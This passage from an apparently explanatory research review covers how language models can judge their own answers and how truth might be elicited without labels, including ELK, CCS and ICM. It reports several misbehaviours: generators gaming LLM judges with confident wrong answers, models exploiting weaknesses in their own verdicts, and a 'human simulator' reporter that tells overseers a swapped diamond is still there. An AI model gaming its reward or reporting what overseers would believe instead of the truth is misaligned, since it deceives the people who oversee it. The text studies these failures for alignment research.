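Rentschler and Roberts suggest that showing the judge the true answer in 1% of cases largely prevented the collapse because it anchored the judge's notion of correctness. The arithmetic of the reward offers another explanation. The reward is the logarithm of the probability of "yes", so a confident "no" costs a great deal. Suppose a sound, right answer gets a "yes" probability of 0.95, while a wrong answer full of assurances gets 0.999 normally and 0.001 when the judge can see the true answer:

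reward for the sound answer = ln 0.95 ≈ −0.051

reward for the padded answer, no known answers = ln 0.999 ≈ −0.001

reward for the padded answer, 1% known answers = 0.99 × ln 0.999 + 0.01 × ln 0.001 ≈ −0.070

The padded answer gets the higher reward only when there are no known answers. On this explanation, the judge could be as easy to fool as before in the other 99% of cases, but training would not push the generator to learn how.

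Some verdicts hold up better under this pressure. He and colleagues trained small models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, and used each model's verdict on its own answers as the reward. After about 200 updates, the verdicts became less accurate as the model exploited their weaknesses. They then recovered, and the share of puzzles the model actually solved kept rising. He and colleagues class this reward as grounded outside the model, like compilers and proof checkers, although the model still does the checking. The model probably succeeds at this because evaluating a short calculation is far easier than finding one that reaches the target.

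The instruction-tuned version of the model started above 60% accuracy and passed 80% with either of two verdict prompts, while the base version improved with only one of them. School mathematics offers no shortcut for checking answers, because the judge has to redo much of the reasoning in a word problem.

### Why exploration cannot correct a wrong majority

A natural remedy for collapse is to pay the model for variety, for example with a bonus for rare answers. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analyse how such terms, which they call exploration, act on a single question. In one version of their model, the reward for an answer is the share of other samples that agree with it. Without exploration, the probability p of each answer then changes at a rate proportional to

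p × (p − A)

where A is the sum of the squares of all the answers' probabilities, or the chance that two samples agree. In the example with 35% and 45%, A is about 0.325 if the remaining answers are all rare. Both leading answers are above that, so both grow at first at the expense of the rare ones. The wrong answer grows more than six times as fast. As it grows, so does A, and once the wrong answer reaches about 48%, the right answer starts to decline.

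Strong enough exploration can stop the decline, but Hwang and Hwang prove that it can't change how the answers rank in probability if it treats them all alike. Before the right answer could overtake the wrong one, it would have to become equally probable. An update that treats all answers alike would then change both equally, so they would stay level. The same is true if the process runs backwards, so they must have been level from the start. An answer that starts behind can therefore never catch up. The proof covers bonuses for rare answers, bonuses for uncertainty, and smoothing towards equal probabilities.

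The proof assumes exact updates to one question at a time. Real training uses random samples and shared weights, and in one of Hwang and Hwang's experiments, the leading answer to some questions did change. But the reward does not make such a change more likely to be towards the truth.

Hwang and Hwang also trained a small mathematics model on 128 problems, chosen so that its most common answer was wrong on half of them:

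| | Before training | Majority reward | Majority reward with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt is right | 35.4% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| At least one of 32 attempts is right | – | 56.1% | 71.0% |
| A separate checker's choice among 32 is right | 60.3% | 52.6% | 56.9% |

The bonus kept more right answers among the samples but erased nearly all the gain in single-attempt accuracy. A separate model trained to score reasoning could then pick out some of the right answers. It did best with samples from the untrained model, so if a good checker is available, training on the majority answer may only remove candidates the checker would have chosen.

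### Transfer between aspects of truth-seeking

To correct a wrong majority, training needs a signal that treats right and wrong answers differently. Where nobody can supply one, a developer might train a model on a related virtue, such as consistency, and hope that its judgement improves too. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* tested this hope. It lists seven ways a model can fail to seek truth:

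- hiding conceptual confusion
- writing to be acceptable
- repeating common wisdom
- confirmation bias
- sycophancy
- inconsistent beliefs
- claims too vague to test

When the fellows trained a model on one measure and tested it on others, the training was useless or harmful about half the time. Only two combinations transferred well. Training for consistency reduced confusion on conceptual questions, and training for accuracy made forecasts more consistent. No training on another measure made forecasts more accurate. It would have been more useful if training for consistency had done so, because consistency can be measured without an answer key. Accuracy didn't carry over between subjects either, as the system prompts that produced better forecasts were no better than others for reviewing academic papers.

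The fellows call the study preliminary, and noise in their measures could have hidden some real transfer. Their automated judge of the first three failures correlated only about 0.6 with human ratings, and their measure of vagueness failed validation.

One kind of training did greatly improve a model on other subjects and other measures. The fellows rewarded the model for mentioning the considerations that people had raised about a question, whatever conclusion it reached. The improvement came mostly from learning to use much longer reasoning. The model seemed to think of more considerations without becoming clearly better at weighing them. When judging its own answers, such a model might raise more objections but be no better at deciding which were sound.

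## Judgments on questions nobody can check

The training methods that most reliably improved verdicts used an answer key. Nobody can write an answer key for some questions, such as whether a plan too complicated for any person to follow will work. A model can still judge its own answer to such a question, but its verdict could depend on what its own information supports or on what a person would believe. The two nearly always agree on questions that people can check. Telling them apart would require questions on which people are wrong without knowing it.

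### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes this problem with a thought experiment. An AI runs the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond. Part of the AI, the predictor, uses camera footage and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out a plan whose video looks good to them. But some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might replace the diamond with a fake while the video still looks perfect.

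The predictor must take the swap into account to predict that video accurately. The developers therefore add a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", and train it on cases that people can judge. A direct translator, which converts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms, would pass this training, but so would a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions.

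| | Diamond stays | Obvious theft | Hidden swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | "there" | "gone" | "gone" |
| Human simulator | "there" | "gone" | "there" |
| Person labelling the video | "there" | "gone" | "there" |

More labels of the same kind can't make training favour the truthful reporter over the human simulator. Both reporters give the right answer on videos that people can judge, so labelling more of these doesn't separate them. If people also label videos with hidden swaps, their labels will be wrong, and training will favour the human simulator because it reproduces their mistakes.

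The labels could instead come from someone who knows more than the video shows. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and record what happened. A reporter that simulated an ordinary viewer would fail on these cases, but one that simulated a tireless viewer, who checks for every trick a person could invent, would pass. It would still miss a swap based on physics that nobody understands. Christiano and colleagues find a similar problem when AI assistants help people understand the vault, because the reporter can simulate a person with assistants.

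Changing the reward may not help either. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers are harder to predict. A human simulator could earn this reward by choosing at random among the explanations that fit the video, using the predictor's internal state as the source of randomness.

Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a proposal if they find one plausible way it could fail. They show that a human simulator would fit the data, but not that training would produce one. Which reporter training produces probably depends on which is easier to compute. If the predictor keeps a simple record of where the diamond is, reading that record should be easier than simulating a person. If it only tracks what occupies each point in space, translating that into the diamond's location takes more computation.

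### Training on easy questions

The simplest proposal is to train a model on easy questions and hope that its judgment carries over to hard ones, which researchers call easy-to-hard generalisation. This could work if the model already understands the hard questions, because the labels on easy questions would then only have to teach it to report what it understands.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report one encouraging result in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They trained a linear probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to distinguish safe sequences of computer commands from ones that installed malware. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B, but only 0.67 with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

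This kind of transfer can also fail within a single subject, as it did when Poulis and colleagues trained probes on one-step sums and tested them on three-step ones. Even the malware result doesn't rule out a human simulator, because people can recognise malware too. Any test that researchers can score has the same problem unless they know something the simulated person wouldn't.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model on judgments of varying quality, with each judgment's quality included in the input, and then asking the model to answer as an ideal judge would. The model might extend the trend from poor judges to good ones all the way to the truth, or only as far as the best judge in its training data.

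### Contrast-consistent search

The other proposal is to find truth without labels, by using the fact that true statements don't contradict one another. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search, or CCS, which applies this to a model's activations:

1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, for example "Is 14 × 14 equal to 197? Yes" and "Is 14 × 14 equal to 197? No".
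2. Record the model's activations at the end of each version.
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". This removes most of the difference that comes from the last word alone.
4. Fit a probe that converts the activations into a probability that each version is true.

If the probe gives the "Yes" version a probability of y and the "No" version a probability of n, the loss for the question is

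loss = (y − (1 − n))² + (min(y, n))²

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that gave every statement a probability of 0.5 would meet that condition, so the right-hand term penalises a probe unless one of the two probabilities is near zero. With y = 0.9 and n = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. With both at 0.5, it is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

The loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues chose the end that gave higher accuracy, so their evaluation used the correct answers for this one choice.

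Across five models and ten datasets, the CCS probe was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted so that each option came up equally often, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put questions with wrong answers at the start of the prompt. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the CCS probe's accuracy did not fall, so the probe was apparently detecting something more stable than the model's answers. However, Burns and colleagues saw similar behaviour when the opening questions had correct answers, which weakens the result as evidence of hidden knowledge. The prefix may have lowered the model's accuracy because it was unfamiliar rather than because it was false.

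### Features that satisfy the same rules

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the CCS loss as well as truth does. For example, both terms of the loss are zero for every question if the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 when the question contains the digit 7, and the reverse when it doesn't. The proof doesn't establish that a linear probe could compute such a property or that fitting the probe would find it. But if the probe does find truth, something other than the loss must have favoured truth over the other properties.

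Farquhar and colleagues tested what probes detect by adding the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS and two simpler methods had separated positive reviews from negative ones well, but their accuracy fell to chance when these words were added. Many of the CCS probes instead perfectly separated prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". In a more realistic version, the prompt said that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

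The probes may not have detected Alice's opinion as such. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could get the same result by detecting whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the prompt's last word.

Their broader objection doesn't depend on what those probes detected. A capable language model needs to represent what various people believe, because this helps it predict what they write. Those beliefs are often coherent. For example, someone who believes the diamond is in the vault also believes it hasn't left. Adding more rules of logic to the loss would therefore exclude probes that detect a random word, but not probes that detect the beliefs of a simulated human.

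### Internal coherence maximization

A later method looks for a set of labels that make sense together. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call it internal coherence maximization, or ICM. Consider two ways of labelling four claims:

| Claim | Labelled by correctness | Labelled "true" if the answer is 196 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 × 14 = 196 | true | true |
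| 14 × 14 = 197 | false | false |
| 13 × 15 = 195 | true | false |
| 13 × 15 = 196 | false | true |

Neither column calls two different answers to the same question true, so both pass a simple test of logic. ICM also measures how well a pretrained model can predict each label from the others:

score = α × Σ log P(label | its claim and all the other labelled claims) − number of contradictions

The constant α, which starts at 50, sets how much predictability counts. A model that has learned arithmetic should predict the labels in the correctness column more easily, which would give that column the higher score.

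Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. It labels a few claims, typically eight, at random.
2. It picks another claim, or one that already has a label, and gives it the label the model considers most likely in view of the rest.
3. If two labels contradict each other, it tries the consistent combinations and keeps the one with the highest score.
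4. It keeps the new set of labels if the score has risen. If the score has fallen by d, it keeps the set with probability e^(−d/T), where T shrinks as the search continues.

With Wen and colleagues' settings, ICM would accept a change that lowered the score by 2 about 82% of the time at the start and about 21% of the time after 1,000 steps. It can therefore escape from a bad set of labels early in the search. After the search ends, the model trains on the labels it produced.

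The table gives the accuracy of Llama models on four tasks. The comparison labels for helpfulness came from individual human raters, and those for the other tasks came from an answer key.

| Task | Trained on comparison labels | Trained on ICM labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging school mathematics solutions | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Judging answers about misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
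| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Choosing which blog post a man wrote | 80.5% | 79.7% | – |

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. On the helpfulness task, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell sharply to about 46%. But much simpler methods, such as removing contradictions from the model's own guesses and training on the result, worked nearly as well as training on the comparison labels in mathematics and helpfulness. When they used over ten times as many examples, training on the comparison labels improved accuracy by about 10 points, while accuracy with most of the simple methods didn't improve or fell sharply. The simple methods may therefore nearly match labelled training only when the training set is small.

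They also found a leak in the misconceptions task, where the consistency rule used the answer key to determine which responses to a question should share a label. If a model correctly labelled one plainly false response, the rule could then give it the right labels for other responses where its confidence was low.

Wen and colleagues built one task to make ICM fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing. The model's concept of a good poem doesn't include this rule, and ICM can find a concept only if the model already tends to sort the examples by it. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves a related result, that such methods succeed when the pretrained model closely approximates the process that generates the data. Nobody knows whether this condition holds for questions that can't be checked.

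### Competing features in more realistic data

Farquhar and colleagues' random words were artificial, so in February 2026 Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on more realistic data. They asked models directly, with and without examples in the prompt. In one version, called bootstrapping, the model had labeled the examples itself in earlier rounds. They also tested CCS and two other probes. One was the easy-to-hard probe trained on number comparisons. The other used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which the "Yes" and "No" activations differ most. No method let the model write out its reasoning.

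One test used Llama 3.1 8B and pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong. Canavan and colleagues added an irrelevant feature to one solution in each pair, chosen at random:

| Added feature | What changed | Effect on the accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The prompt mentioned a professor who had given the same answer | Fell by more than 10 points |
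| Punctuation | The solution had extra full stops, exclamation marks and question marks | Stayed within 5 points |
| Tense | The solution was in the past or future tense | Stayed within 2 points |

The methods may follow whichever difference between the statements stands out most to the model. On ordinary benchmarks that difference is often truth, so salience would work as a proxy for truth there, but it would fail when something else stands out more.

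A second test used political statements with uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. Every method's output matched the political labels better than the factual ones when the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, and nearly every method's output still did when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct. Similarly, when the prompt asked whether an online comment was sexually explicit, most methods' output matched the toxicity labels at least as well as the explicitness labels.

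The last test mixed mathematics solutions with claims about values, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give right solutions very high scores, wrong solutions very low ones, and value claims scores in between. Canavan and colleagues measured this as

relative confidence = ½ × variance of the mathematics scores / variance of an equal mixture of both sets of scores

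Relative confidence is 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution, and about 94% if they have the same average but the mathematics scores are spread four times as widely. With Llama 3.1 70B, some methods separated right solutions from wrong ones with an AUROC above 0.8, but every label-free or easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 60%.

CCS scored low because it mostly learned to tell mathematics from politics, which Canavan and colleagues attribute to the unrealistically large difference between the two kinds of text. Bootstrapping scored low because it treated value claims as ordinary facts. It came to mark every politically liberal answer as correct, according to the researchers' own summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026).

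### Combining methods

Easy labels and logical consistency have different weaknesses, so using both might work better than using either alone. Canavan and colleagues trained probes simultaneously on labels for the easy questions and on the CCS consistency loss for the hard ones. They also combined the scores of up to 256 probes, reasoning that at least one might detect truth even if the most prominent one did not.

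Some ensembles reversed the sign of any probe that disagreed with the majority and then added up the scores. If most of the probes respond to political leaning, this strengthens that signal. Other ensembles gave more weight to probes that did well on the easy questions. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on those questions got about 55 times the weight of a probe at chance. This weighting should exclude features that are useless on the easy questions, but a probe that detected human belief would do as well on them as one that detected truth.

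Only ensembles of PCA probes matched factual correctness better than political leaning when the prompt specified correctness, and they still had the same problem with online comments. Canavan and colleagues also tried a fix from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which sorts the activations into clusters and normalises each one separately to remove distracting features. It made no appreciable difference to accuracy when the professor's answer was in the prompt.

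### The case for the defence

Defenders of these methods can object that following the professor was reasonable. Professors are usually right about school mathematics, and nothing in the prompt indicated that this one would be right only half the time. A small model that can't write out its working may do well to give weight to an expert's answer. Agreement with the professor could then have a larger effect than punctuation because it is better evidence, not because it is more salient. Canavan and colleagues did not measure salience separately, so the size of the effect can't confirm their explanation.

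The objection applies to only some of the results. The words "Banana" and "Shed" are not evidence of anything, yet probes tracked them. In the political statements, political leaning did not predict factual correctness either. If Llama had not known the facts, the methods would have matched both correctness and political leaning at about chance level, but they matched political leaning.

These experiments don't show how often the methods fail in ordinary use, where prompts rarely contain a prominent feature unrelated to the truth. Extra punctuation and changes of tense did little harm. But without an answer key, a developer might not notice that a method had found the wrong feature.

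Another defence is that a model may represent only a few sets of beliefs coherently enough to be mistaken for truth, so researchers could find them all and choose among them. One way to tell them apart would be to use questions too hard for people, where a signal for human belief should be close to 50%, while a signal for the model's own belief could be near 0% or 100%. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there would be only a few sets, since it would be useful for a model to represent the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. This test would also fail in the SmartVault, because a person watching the video of a hidden swap would be confident that the diamond was safe.

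The best evidence for the defence comes from the blog posts in Wen and colleagues' study. Human annotators identified the man's post only 60% of the time, but the model trained on ICM labels did so about 80% of the time, so it can't have been imitating the annotators' judgments. The gain from ICM may be small, since Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75% from the same kind of model just by asking it. The task also differs from the SmartVault because blogs contain many examples of how men and women write, so a model can learn the pattern even if no reader has noticed it. If every text about a subject repeats the same false belief, a model that learns only from those texts has no such pattern to learn.
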